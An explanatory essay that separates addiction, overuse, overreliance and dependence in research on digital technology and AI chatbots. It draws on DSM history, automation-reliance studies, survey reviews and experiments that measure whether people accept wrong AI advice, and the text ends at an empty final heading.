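# Addiction, overuse, overreliance and dependence in research on digital technology, and how to avoid calling ordinary use a disorder

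## What addiction, overuse, overreliance and dependence mean

Researchers have studied for decades whether some ways of using digital technology harm people. They began with the internet and video games, then studied smartphones and social media, and, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, AI chatbots. They often use the terms addiction, overuse, overreliance and dependence interchangeably, although the terms come from different fields and have different meanings. *Addiction* is a lasting pattern of use that a person cannot control and continues despite serious harm to their life. *Overuse* is more use than some stated standard allows. *Overreliance* means accepting a tool's output when one should have rejected or checked it. *Dependence* means needing something in order to function as usual.

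A coffee drinker can fit some of these terms without fitting the others. Suppose an office worker drinks four cups a day and is dependent on coffee, because she gets a headache whenever she skips it. If her doctor has told her to stop at two cups, she also overuses it. She is addicted only if she keeps failing to cut down while the coffee does her serious harm. Overreliance does not apply, because coffee gives no answers that she could have checked.

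### Addiction and dependence in medicine

In *What Is Addiction?*, Kranzler and Li (2008) follow the Oxford English Dictionary in tracing the word to Roman law, where it meant a court formally handing a person over to a master. Loss of control is still central to the idea. Doctors who call a patient addicted to a drug mean that the patient repeatedly fails to limit or stop use despite wanting to (*impaired control*), and keeps taking the drug while it damages their health, work or family.

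Physical dependence, as distinct from addiction, is the body's adjustment to a drug. O'Brien, Volkow and Li (2006), in *What's in a Word?*, describe how it develops. An animal starts to adapt after its first dose of an opiate, so the second dose has a weaker effect (tolerance). After several days on the drug, a sudden stop causes withdrawal symptoms, which vary with the dose and the length of treatment. The same adjustment happens with medicines that few people would think of as addictive, such as antidepressants and beta-blockers.

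A person can be dependent on a drug without being addicted to it, or addicted without being dependent, so dependence in this sense is not a milder form of addiction. *Drug dependence is not addiction—and it matters* (Szalavitz, Rigg and Wakeman, 2021) reports that nearly everyone who takes opioids for months becomes dependent, while about 8% or fewer of those who take them long-term for chronic pain become addicted. The typical patient would have withdrawal symptoms if she suddenly stopped taking the drug, but she takes the dose her doctor prescribed, and it may be what allows her to work. People who give up cocaine, by contrast, do not have the vomiting and sweating of heroin withdrawal, but they typically crave the drug and may return to it.

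For 26 years, the standard American reference book, the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), used "dependence" for both addiction and physical dependence. In the 1980s, the committee revising it agreed to define the condition as compulsive drug-seeking but disagreed about what to call it. Some members wanted "addiction", to distinguish the condition from physical dependence. Others found that word pejorative and thought "dependence" was more neutral and easier to apply to alcohol and nicotine. According to O'Brien, who sat on the committee, "dependence" won by one vote. The term appeared in the 1987 edition and stayed in the next one, DSM-IV, in 1994.

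O'Brien and colleagues call the choice a serious mistake. Clinicians who saw tolerance and withdrawal took them for addiction and withheld pain relief, and some patients refused opioids they needed because they feared becoming dependent. They give no count of such cases in their editorial, but Szalavitz and colleagues cite a later study that gives some idea of the scale. Researchers reviewed the records of 520 American veterans with a diagnostic code for opioid use, abuse or dependence. Only 57.7% showed clear signs of an opioid use disorder, and nearly a fifth were taking opioids for chronic pain and showed no sign of addiction. Codes can be wrong for many reasons, and the study covers one health system, but confusing the two meanings would lead to miscoding patients like those in the last group.

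DSM-5 dropped "dependence" as the name of a diagnosis in 2013. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* (Hasin and colleagues, 2013) sets out the reasoning of the work group responsible, much of which was statistical. DSM-IV had separate diagnoses of abuse and dependence, but data from more than 200,000 people indicated that the criteria for both, apart from legal problems, reflected one underlying condition. The group merged them into "substance use disorder", which a clinician diagnoses when a person meets at least two of 11 criteria. Tolerance and withdrawal are two of the 11, so a pain patient whose body had adapted to her medicine would have qualified on those alone. The group therefore specified that, under medical supervision, these two signs without any others do not amount to a disorder.

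Replacing "dependence" with "addiction" was contested. *Please, Not "Addiction" in DSM-V* (2006), a letter replying to the editorial, conceded that "dependence" was a bad label but called "addiction" unscientific, stigmatising and overused, giving "addicted to my cell-phone" as an example. The work group voted for a chapter title without "addiction", but the association's trustees chose one that contains the word. Outside the United States, "dependence" is still used. Saunders (2017), in *Substance use and addictive disorders in DSM 5 and ICD 10*, notes that the draft of ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, kept "dependence" as its central diagnosis and tied it to an inner drive to use the substance. Readers who see "dependence" in a clinical paper therefore need to check which manual the paper follows.

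DSM-5 recognizes caffeine withdrawal as a diagnosis when the symptoms cause significant distress or impairment, but it lists caffeine use disorder, the counterpart of addiction, only as a condition for further study. *Common questions and misconceptions about caffeine supplementation* explains that the proposed criteria for the disorder require withdrawal, a persistent wish or failed effort to cut down, and continued use despite known harm. A withdrawal headache alone would not meet them. The criteria are stricter than those for other substances, partly because the disorder's clinical importance is still unclear. Some people do report that they cannot cut down, according to *Prevalence and Correlates of Caffeine Use Disorder Symptoms*, although caffeine at recommended doses is not generally linked to poor health.

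### Depending on a tool, depending on company

Software has no dose, and a blood test can't detect its use, so anyone who claims that a person depends on software should say what the person needs it for.

*Instrumental dependence* is being unable to do a task, or to do it as well, without the tool. The office worker has it if she cannot write a decent report before her first cup of coffee, and so does a programmer who can no longer write a working script without a chatbot. Szalavitz and colleagues point out that needing something to function is not pathological in itself, citing insulin and blood thinners. Whether the programmer's need matters depends on what happens when the chatbot is unavailable or wrong.

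*Emotional dependence* is needing the tool, or a felt relationship with it, for comfort or emotional stability. The idea comes from the psychology of close relationships, where one person depends on another for reassurance and feels unsteady when the other is away. Some of this need is part of any close bond. Medicine has a related term, psychological dependence, which the glossary of a *Case report* on opioid withdrawal in cancer pain defines as a subjective sense of needing a substance, either for its good effects or to avoid feeling bad without it. Someone who drinks a morning coffee because the day feels wrong without it would fit that definition. With a chatbot, a person can come to need a character who appears to answer back.

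When Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, removed its erotic role-play function, researchers studying a Reddit forum found users writing of grief, anger and loss. Vasiliu (2026), a psychiatrist, compares these reactions to withdrawal in the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, and takes them as a sign that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to addiction. The grief is good evidence that the users who posted had come to need the companion, but it is little evidence of whether they had ever tried to stop and failed. People also grieve for friends, and that is not usually taken as a sign of addiction.

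### Overuse needs a standard

Saying that someone uses a chatbot "too much" only makes sense relative to a standard, such as the person's own goal, a health limit or a school rule. Our office worker's four cups are overuse if her doctor's limit is two, but would be ordinary use if the limit were five.

Even specialists in addiction find excess hard to define. Auriacombe and Serre (2018) describe two ways to define it: one sets a threshold of quantity or frequency in advance, and the other counts any amount as excessive if it has bad consequences. The second is a problem for research because, if harm is part of what "overuse" means, the finding that overuse goes together with harm is true by definition.

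A threshold avoids this circularity, but someone has to justify the number. Hasin and colleagues report that the DSM-5 work group considered making the amount consumed a criterion for substance use disorder but decided against it. Five or more drinks on an occasion for men, and four or more for women, fitted well with the other criteria in the American population, but a similar measure worsened the statistical fit in another analysis. The measure's value for cannabis users was also unclear, and there was no common measure of alcohol consumption across countries. An hour with a chatbot is even harder to standardise than a drink, since the user may spend it doing paid work or talking when they had meant to be asleep.

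Two further labels distinguish how much someone uses a technology from whether that use causes problems. *High engagement* is frequent, absorbed or enthusiastic use without loss of control or significant harm. *Problematic use* is use that is hard to regulate and interferes with other parts of life. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic AI use in nearly the same words. The term is a research label, not a diagnosis. Someone who uses a chatbot all day may show only high engagement, while an hour of use at two every morning may be problematic if the person has resolved to stop.

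### Reliance and overreliance in research on automation

The concept of overreliance comes from separate research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who work with automatic systems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined four terms for how people deal with automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the system or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how the people in it will then perform.

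*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a case of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It also describes the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Reliance, meaning acting on what a tool provides, is neither good nor bad in itself, but it becomes a problem when it doesn't match what the tool can do.

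Lee and See also distinguish trust from reliance, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something, while reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes intentions, but intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances permit. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust in chatbots therefore does not measure reliance on them. Nor does it measure overreliance, since a researcher would also have to know whether the advice was right.

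Overreliance also differs from addiction in its time scale, since it can occur in a single use. If the office worker asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller and accepts a wrong answer without checking it, she has overrelied on the chatbot, even if she never uses it again. Suh and colleagues make a similar distinction, in which reliance concerns whether a person rightly accepts or rejects an output on a given task, while problematic use concerns whether the person can regulate their engagement at all.

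### What makes a condition a disorder

Calling a pattern of use an addiction suggests that the person has a disorder, which requires more than a bad outcome. In the most discussed account of what else is required, published in 1992, the American theorist of psychiatry Jerome Wakefield argued that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction", with both harm and dysfunction present. Harm is judged by a society's standards of what is bad for the person, while dysfunction is meant to be a matter of fact: some mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection designed it to do. Post-traumatic stress counts as a disorder, on his view, because the person's coping mechanisms have often still not restored balance months or years after the danger has gone.

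The analysis distinguishes between two coffee drinkers. The office worker's headache is unpleasant, but it comes from a body adapting as healthy bodies do, so there is no dysfunction. (DSM-5 nonetheless includes a diagnosis of caffeine withdrawal, so it does not follow Wakefield exactly.) The other drinker has a heart condition, knows that coffee makes it worse, and has tried for years to stop. Coffee is harming this drinker, and there is some reason to think that an ordinary capacity for self-control has failed.

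Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, dispute the evolutionary half of Wakefield's definition. They argue that many human abilities, probably including arithmetic, are by-products of evolution that natural selection never shaped for their present purpose. Neurologists regard acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate, as a disorder, but Wakefield's definition would exclude it because no evolved function has failed. Widening the definition to cover functions that an ability took on later would include too much, since an athlete who could no longer earn a living because her body had worn out would then have a disorder. They conclude that "disorder", like the everyday categories that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied, has no sharp boundary in nature.

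The objection matters for digital technology because humans did not evolve to use chatbots. A defender of Wakefield can reply that what has failed is an older, more general capacity to stop doing what hurts you. That seems right but incomplete. Lilienfeld and Marino also observe that natural selection leaves people varying widely around any average, so evolution sets no correct level of self-control against which to call someone's level a failure. Philosophers are still arguing the point with Wakefield in the collection *Defining Mental Disorder*. His critics here do not dispute that harm plays a key part. Whichever side is right, a study of technology use should still show harm and, separately, that something in the person's control over their use has broken down.

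*Pathologising* is treating behaviour as a disorder without the evidence needed to diagnose one. ICD-11 has formal criteria for gaming disorder, but Vasiliu points out that neither it nor the DSM recognises a disorder of chatbot use. Suh and colleagues repeat a warning from before ChatGPT that researchers should not treat frequent use as problematic unless there is impaired control or disrupted functioning. They think this applies especially to conversational AI, where heavy use may be purposeful. To count as evidence of a disorder, disrupted functioning must amount to *functional impairment*, meaning significant damage to work, study, health, relationships or self-care. Overreliance can still cause serious harm when no one has a disorder, as it did when the crew of the *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on automated navigation and the ship ran aground.

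### One word for two things, two words for one

Psychologists have named two errors that vocabulary can cause in research. The *jingle* error, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. The *jangle* error, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

"Dependence" has several meanings: it can be a pain patient's adaptation to a drug, the old DSM diagnosis, a programmer's loss of skill or a Replika user's need for company. "Abuse" also has more than one, since the older DSM applies it to what the drug user does and research on automation applies it to what the designer does. Vasiliu shows how hard it is to use such terms consistently. He defines his terms and ranks them by severity, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the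 top. Yet he allows that dependence on a chatbot may involve no loss of control and no clear impairment, so it is odd to rank it above problematic use. He also keeps each study's own wording when he reports findings, such as "AI dependence" in 17% of a sample of Chinese adolescents and "addictive patterns" in 33% of a sample of Zimbabwean students, so a reader can't tell from the labels whether the studies counted the same thing.

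The survey by Suh and colleagues is a good example of a jangle (two names for the same thing) because they noticed the overlap and removed it. They gave 114 adults a scale of problematic AI use and also asked about AI dependence. They dropped two questions from the scale, one about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and one about failed attempts to cut down, because the dependence questions already covered both. If they had kept those questions, the same complaints would have raised both scores. Part of any correlation between "problematic use" and "dependence" would then have come from asking the same questions twice, even though it would have looked like a finding about two separate *constructs* (the things a questionnaire is meant to measure).

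## Deciding which claim a study is making

A label such as "AI dependence" is neither true nor false, so anyone designing or judging a study has to replace it with a claim about particular people that some observation could prove wrong. The table below does this for five labels. It includes the last two columns because people who hear a label also draw conclusions about who or what is at fault and what to do.

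| Label | What must be true | What would refute it | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The person keeps failing to limit use and carries on despite serious harm to their life | They cut down when they try, or the use does them no serious harm | The person's control over their use, which a product's design may weaken | Treatment |
| Overuse | Use exceeds a limit that someone has stated and can defend | Use stays within the limit, or nobody can name one | The person's habits, or a badly chosen limit | A time limit |
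| Overreliance | The person accepts output that they should have rejected or checked | They reject wrong output and check where a mistake would be costly | A mismatch between how much the person checks and how often the tool errs | Better checking, and time to do it |
| Instrumental dependence | The person cannot do the task, or does it worse, without the tool | They do it equally well without the tool | A skill that has faded or that the person never learned | Practice without the tool |
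| Emotional dependence | The person needs the tool, or a felt relationship with it, for comfort or stability | They stay steady when it is unavailable | An unmet need for company, or a product that encourages attachment | Social support, or a redesign of the product |

The refutation column is the most useful one for judging a study. A survey that asks people only how often they use a chatbot can't test a claim of addiction, overreliance or dependence, because no answer could count against the claim. It could test a claim of overuse if the researchers had said how much use is too much.

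Most of these claims can be true without the others, as with the coffee drinker. The exception is addiction, which implies overuse. Someone who is addicted repeatedly exceeds a limit they want to keep, so they overuse the tool by their own standard.

### Four users

Consider a programmer who uses AI eight hours a day and is content. Eight hours is a normal working day, so the number mostly shows that she has a job. She is within every limit that she, her doctor and her employer have set, so she does not overuse the tool. She isn't addicted either, because her use does her no serious harm. (Her contentment alone would not settle this, since someone who has never tried to cut down doesn't know whether she can.)

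The programmer may still overrely on the tool, meaning that she accepts faulty code she should have caught. Contented users can do that as easily as anyone else. She may also have lost the ability to write the code herself, which a few days without the tool would reveal. That loss would matter only to the extent that she will sometimes have to work without it.

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot for last year's sales in six countries, pastes the answer into a report and sends it to a client. Two of the figures are wrong. He spent five minutes with the chatbot that week, so he would score low on any questionnaire about cravings or lost sleep, and a time limit would not have prevented the mistake. The claim to investigate is overreliance, but the wrong figures alone do not prove it. He may have checked them against the best source he had, which contained the same errors. Or he may have had ten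 minutes for a job that needed an hour, in which case he did overrely on the chatbot, but much of the fault lies with whoever set the deadline.

A student gets good marks for coursework that she does with AI, then fails an exam where she can't use it. This looks like instrumental dependence, but the exam may have been harder than the coursework, she may panic in exams, or she may have been failing before she used a chatbot. Giving her comparable tasks with and without the tool would be a fairer test. Advice to check the chatbot's output more carefully wouldn't address the problem, because every answer she handed in may have been correct. If the course is supposed to teach her to do the work herself, she needs practice without AI.

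The hardest case is a man who loses sleep and work to nightly role-play with a chatbot character. He is clearly harmed, and he overuses the chatbot by any sensible limit meant to protect his sleep. But we can't tell whether he is addicted without knowing whether he has tried to stop and failed, or whether he is emotionally dependent without knowing how he copes on a night when the character is unavailable. He could be both. He could also be neither, if depression had already ruined his sleep and he uses the chatbot to fill the long nights.

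Vasiliu describes a real patient much like him. The man was 50, had a history of depression, and had given ChatGPT the identity of his idol. He eventually created five virtual lovers based on that idol and spent about two hours a day with them, while his sleep and work suffered. The case first appeared in a paper with "ChatGPT addiction" in its title, although Vasiliu's summary mentions no failed attempt to stop. With his psychiatrist's agreement, the man replaced the lovers with two characters resembling caring sisters and left out love themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days. We can't tell from a single case whether the change caused the improvement, but the man had at least some control over his use, since he could rewrite the characters and keep to the new rules.

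### What researchers define and what they measure

Researchers often state one of these claims and measure another. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) documented this problem in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies of addiction to AI, dependence on it and other problematic use. They searched two large databases in July 2025, found 1,664 records and kept 37 peer-reviewed studies with original data. Three of these were published in 2023 and 21 in 2025. Seventeen of the studies took place in China, and 20 of the 37 used college or university students. Almost all were surveys, and most questioned people only once.

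Dependence was the most common subject. By the reviewers' list, 24 of the 37 studies set out to examine it, but their definitions often differed. Eight defined it in terms of reliance or overreliance, four in terms of addiction and three in terms of compulsive use. Seven did not define it, and the reviewers list no substitute term for the other two. One study of "problematic use" also lacked a definition, bringing the total without one to eight of the 37.

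The reviewers sorted the other studies into three strands. Sixteen studies treated their subject as behavioural addiction or compulsive use, nine as cognitive overreliance (letting AI do one's thinking) and six as psychological or emotional dependence. Two studies belonged to two strands. These strands are still fairly coarse. The overreliance strand covers both accepting wrong answers uncritically and losing one's own skills, so it would include both the analyst and the student.

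Dagnino and colleagues then read the available questionnaires to see what the questions measured. The table below tallies their results for 31 studies, three of which appear twice.

| What the authors set out to study | Questions on addiction or compulsive use | Questions on overreliance | Questions on emotional dependence | Mixed, unclear or unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
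| Overreliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No definition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Only ten of the 26 studies here that had a definition used questions that matched it, even in part. The mismatch is worst for emotional dependence. Of the six studies on it, one measured it as such and four asked about addiction instead. One of those four reported "AI dependence" in 17% of a sample of Chinese adolescents, a figure that Vasiliu quotes. Its questions were adapted from a smartphone addiction scale, so the 17% can't be read as the share of adolescents who need a chatbot for comfort.

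Questions about addiction are common because researchers often adapt existing scales for social media, smartphones or gaming. Rizvi, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025) consider this a conceptual limitation. Dagnino and colleagues explain that a chatbot, unlike a gambling machine, can adapt to a user's mood and simulate understanding. Someone may come to prefer its company to that of other people, and questions about tolerance and withdrawal were not designed to detect that.

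Researchers can also give different labels to what the same questions measure. Five of the studies used the same short scale of AI dependence, but their authors variously described the subject as compulsive use, addiction or overreliance. News coverage can add another label. The Decoder's *AI addiction* reported on a survey of 300 students who had used ChatGPT. The researchers had called their subject "AI dependency" and defined it as excessive reliance, but their scale was adapted from one for Facebook addiction, according to Dagnino and colleagues. The headline was therefore closer to the questionnaire than the researchers' definition was.

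The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because deciding what a question measures takes judgement, as the reviewers acknowledge. They report how often two of them agreed when screening abstracts, but not when classifying questions. They list three studies as using the same adapted Facebook scale, but class the questions as measuring addiction in two of them and overreliance in the third.

A larger limitation is that the review's search terms included "addiction", "compulsive" and "AI dependence" but not "reliance" or "overreliance". It probably missed many experiments in which researchers give people wrong advice and record whether they accept it. Such experiments measure overreliance far more directly than a questionnaire can. The review is good evidence of confusion in survey research on dependence and addiction, but it provides little evidence about experimental research on overreliance.

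More recent papers have similar problems. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Addicted to AI?*, surveyed 565 students on teacher-training courses in China. Their title asks about addiction, their subject is "dependency", and they define it as behavioural over-reliance, which for them includes struggling to finish work without AI as well as accepting its answers unchecked. They deserve credit for stating this openly and for leaving emotional experience out of the definition. Still, their results bear on different claims:

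- 79% agreed that AI had become an indispensable part of their learning. This suggests instrumental dependence, though only a test without AI could confirm it.
- 31% agreed that they couldn't be bothered to verify AI's conclusions. This suggests overreliance, but we don't know how many of the conclusions were wrong or important enough to check.
- 47% hoped to reduce their dependence on AI. Wanting to cut down is not the same as trying and failing, so this is not evidence of addiction.

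A study can define dependence clearly and still ask questions that don't measure it. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, define dependence by symptoms close to those of addiction, such as difficulty cutting down and interference with study or work. In their experiment, 546 people viewed the same chatbot dialogue, labelled for one group as containing fabricated information and for the other as verified as accurate. The group told that it contained fabricated information then reported less dependence. The label probably changed people's opinion of AI and, through that, their answers, since a label on one dialogue could hardly have changed their long-standing ability to control their use.

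### Whether dependence is a kind of addiction

Researchers also disagree about how the labels relate to each other. Dagnino and colleagues quote two conflicting papers. Frenkenberg and Hochman (2025) wrote in *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* that "AI dependency is now being recognized as a specific form of behavioral addiction". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From assistance to reliance* that dependence may lead to problems such as poor time management but "generally does not reach the severity associated with addiction".

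More data would not resolve this, because the two groups use "dependence" to mean different things. Their questionnaires add to the confusion. Frenkenberg and Hochman regard dependence as addiction, but they used a scale whose five components include fear of becoming obsolete and a need for approval from others, and do not include loss of control. Li and colleagues regard dependence as milder than addiction, but they built a two-part scale in which one part covers withdrawal, tolerance and impaired functioning, which are symptoms of addiction.

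Vasiliu separated the terms more carefully than most, but his definitions are still hard to reconcile. He ranks problematic use, dependence and addiction in a pyramid in which each level includes the one below it. He defines problematic use, the base, by functional impairment, psychological distress or both, so everyone who is dependent must be impaired or distressed. But he defines dependence as psychological reliance with frequent use and a perceived need, which may involve no clear impairment.

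The contented programmer shows why this doesn't work. She uses AI constantly and feels that she needs it, so she could well count as dependent. But she is neither impaired nor distressed, so she would be on the second level of the pyramid without qualifying for the first. Vasiliu's definition of dependence does not mention distress. Requiring distress, even where there is no impairment, would repair the pyramid, but the programmer would then no longer count as dependent.

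The top and bottom levels also overlap. Later in the review, Vasiliu tentatively proposes identifying problematic use, the lowest level, when "several" of these criteria are present: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and continued use despite known harm. But he already lists loss of control and continued use despite harm among the core criteria of addiction, the highest level, so a person could be classed as a problematic user for showing signs of addiction.

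Other papers relate the same terms differently. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats dependency as less severe than problematic use, which it reserves for patterns with loss of control and persistent negative consequences. *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* (Liu, Zhuang and Wang, 2026) makes problematic use the broadest term and dependence one form of it, and credits this arrangement to Dagnino and colleagues. A teacher who hears that a student is "dependent on AI" would therefore need to know which paper's definition the speaker meant before deciding how worried to be.

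The underlying mistake is to rank the terms by severity, because no single quantity increases from overreliance through dependence to addiction. The analyst does not have a mild form of what the man with the role-play habit may have. If the analyst's client makes a large investment based on the wrong figures, the analyst's five minutes with a chatbot could do more damage than the other man's months of lost sleep.

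### The case for a loose term

Some vagueness may be reasonable in such a young field. Vasiliu argues that unclear criteria are normal for a new phenomenon, and he expects them to improve as they did for other behavioural addictions, some of which are now in the diagnostic manuals. Dagnino and colleagues want researchers to be explicit about what they are studying but warn against settling on a single definition too early. A broad term is also useful in practice, since they needed one to bring the 37 studies together.

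They also suspect that the problems reinforce each other. A chatbot that is always available is easy to delegate work to and to confide in, so a student who starts by using it for essays may gradually become attached to it. A researcher who measured only her schoolwork would miss the attachment. One study in their review gives this idea some support, since it measured emotional attachment to a chatbot and found signs of tolerance and withdrawal.

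Researchers mostly can't yet combine results from different studies of "problematic AI use" or "AI dependence", as they should be able to if each label referred to one phenomenon. He and colleagues judged their 64 sources too varied for a pooled estimate, partly because of inconsistent measurement. Dagnino and colleagues could not combine the results for most outcomes either. The studies also differed in design and in the people they surveyed, so the labels are not the only cause.

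We would also expect people with the same problem to share some causes. Limited evidence suggests that addiction and overreliance may have different ones. In one of the reviewed studies, college students with less confidence in their abilities scored higher on questions about addiction. In another, students with more confidence in their academic abilities scored higher on questions about overreliance. If both findings are correct, a researcher who combined the two groups under "AI dependence" might wrongly conclude that confidence makes no difference.

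These users also need different remedies. The analyst needs to check his figures, the student needs practice without AI, and the programmer may need nothing. Remedies may differ even among people who describe themselves as addicted. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that researchers analysed posts in online forums, distinguished three types of chatbot addiction and suggested a different recovery strategy for each. Forum posts can't show that the strategies work, but they give a reason to doubt that one treatment would suit everyone.

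The best argument for a loose term is that the problems may feed each other, but testing this requires measuring them separately. Jiang and Wang left questions about attachment out of their dependency score and asked them separately, avoiding the kind of overlap that Suh and colleagues removed from their survey. They found that students who felt more attached to AI also scored higher on dependency (a standardised coefficient of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for impulsivity, the strongest predictor).

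A scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu takes the opposite approach, grouping questions about frequent use, copying output unchanged and feeling uncomfortable without AI under the heading of dependence. A heavy user who checks everything could get the same total score as an occasional user who checks nothing.

A loose term is useful for searching the literature, but a hypothesis or questionnaire needs one of the specific claims. Dagnino and colleagues suggest a general test: use is problematic only if it leads to genuine functional impairment, loss of control or distress. They use it to separate harmful use from what they call adaptive delegation, such as relying on a calculator for routine sums. The test rightly excludes the contented programmer, but it also excludes the analyst, who is healthy and in full control of his use but doesn't know he has sent his client the wrong figures.

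## Testing whether people accept AI answers they should reject

A researcher can't tell whether someone like the analyst overrelies on a chatbot just by counting how often he accepts its answers. Suppose the chatbot gets 96 of 100 questions right, while the analyst gets 80 right on his own. If he accepts every answer, he gets 96 right. If he rejects ten answers at random and uses his own instead, he relies on the chatbot less but can expect only about 94 right. A colleague who accepts just four answers relies on it even less, but those could be the four wrong ones.

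Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain that a person who can't detect an AI's errors should always follow its advice if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. But many errors follow a pattern. An analyst who knows that a chatbot often confuses calendar years with financial years can reject its answers where this matters, and do better than either would alone. A study of overreliance therefore has to test whether people can tell wrong advice from right.

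A questionnaire about trust can't replace a test of whether people accept AI answers they should reject. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system tended to follow its recommendations more often, but their questionnaire scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it (r = 0.425).

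### Answer, advice, answer

The standard experiment comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. In the version by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online each read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each review was genuine or fake, before and after seeing a text classifier's answer.

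The first answer shows what the person would have done without the advice. If someone ends up agreeing with a wrong verdict, the AI may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake on their own. The table below gives invented results for ten participants, who make 160 judgements in total. Half of the AI's verdicts are wrong.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
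|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 (switched) | 12 (held firm) |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 35 (held firm) | 15 (switched) |
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the first two rows, where the person and the AI disagree, and calculate two measures from them:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Here it is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%.
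- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm. Here it is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%.

Overreliance is one minus the second measure, so it is 30% in this example. A cruder method would count how often the final answer agreed with the AI across all 80 cases of wrong advice. That gives 45 out of 80, or 56%, but in 30 of those 45 cases the AI only confirmed a mistake the person had already made.

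A study needs both measures, because someone who never listens to the AI has perfect self-reliance and someone who always follows its advice has perfect AI reliance. A design change can also improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to right advice more often when its explanation included examples than when it only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

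In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the verdict switched to right advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.9%, so their overreliance was 28.1%. A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. They switched to right advice more often (38.9%) and resisted wrong advice about as often (69.5%). Both groups rejected right advice at a higher rate than they accepted wrong advice.

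These figures are hard to interpret because the task was so difficult. In the group without explanations, 55.5% of first answers were right, and chance alone would give 50%. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, about four in five of their right first answers were lucky guesses. Abandoning a guess because a computer disagrees is hardly a failure to use one's judgement. Questions with more than two possible answers would reduce this problem, as would analysing confident first answers separately.

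The method also works less well when people have no answer in mind before they ask the chatbot. The analyst who asks for sales figures in six countries, for example, would have to guess if an experiment required him to answer first. If both his guess and the chatbot's answer were wrong, the measure would leave the case out. Having to answer first may also make people think harder than they normally would. For questions like the analyst's, it is better to compare people who have the chatbot with a similar group who don't.

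### When checking is worth the time

Schemmer and colleagues count every switch from a right answer to a wrong one as overreliance, even if switching was sensible given what the person knew. But whether they *should* have checked the advice depends partly on what checking costs. A simple rule is to check when

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of the check.

Suppose 4% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a check catches 75% of the errors, and an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes of work. Checking an answer then prevents 0.04 × 0.75 × 100 = 3 minutes of wasted work on average. If the check takes 5 minutes, accepting the answer unchecked is reasonable, even though 4% of answers will be wrong. If an error would waste 1,000 minutes, the same check prevents 30 minutes of wasted work on average, and skipping it is overreliance. Checking is worth the time when an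 error would waste more than about 167 minutes.

Accepting a wrong AI answer is overreliance if the person should have checked it, and bad luck if they had little reason to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers should have checked, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and nearly always reveals whether it exists, while the damage to a client and a career can be large. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Mongolia to settle a bet has much less reason to check.

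There is some evidence that the effort of checking an answer affects whether people accept it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand, as we would expect if such explanations made answers easier to check.

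People can follow the rule and still overrely if their estimates are wrong. They have to estimate the error rate for the kind of question they are asking, which may be much higher than the chatbot's average. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users take fluent, confident language as a sign of reliability, which would lead them to underestimate the error rate. People may also leave out losses that fall on someone else. The analyst would spend five minutes of his own time, but his client would bear most of the loss from a bad investment.

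### How often people accept wrong answers

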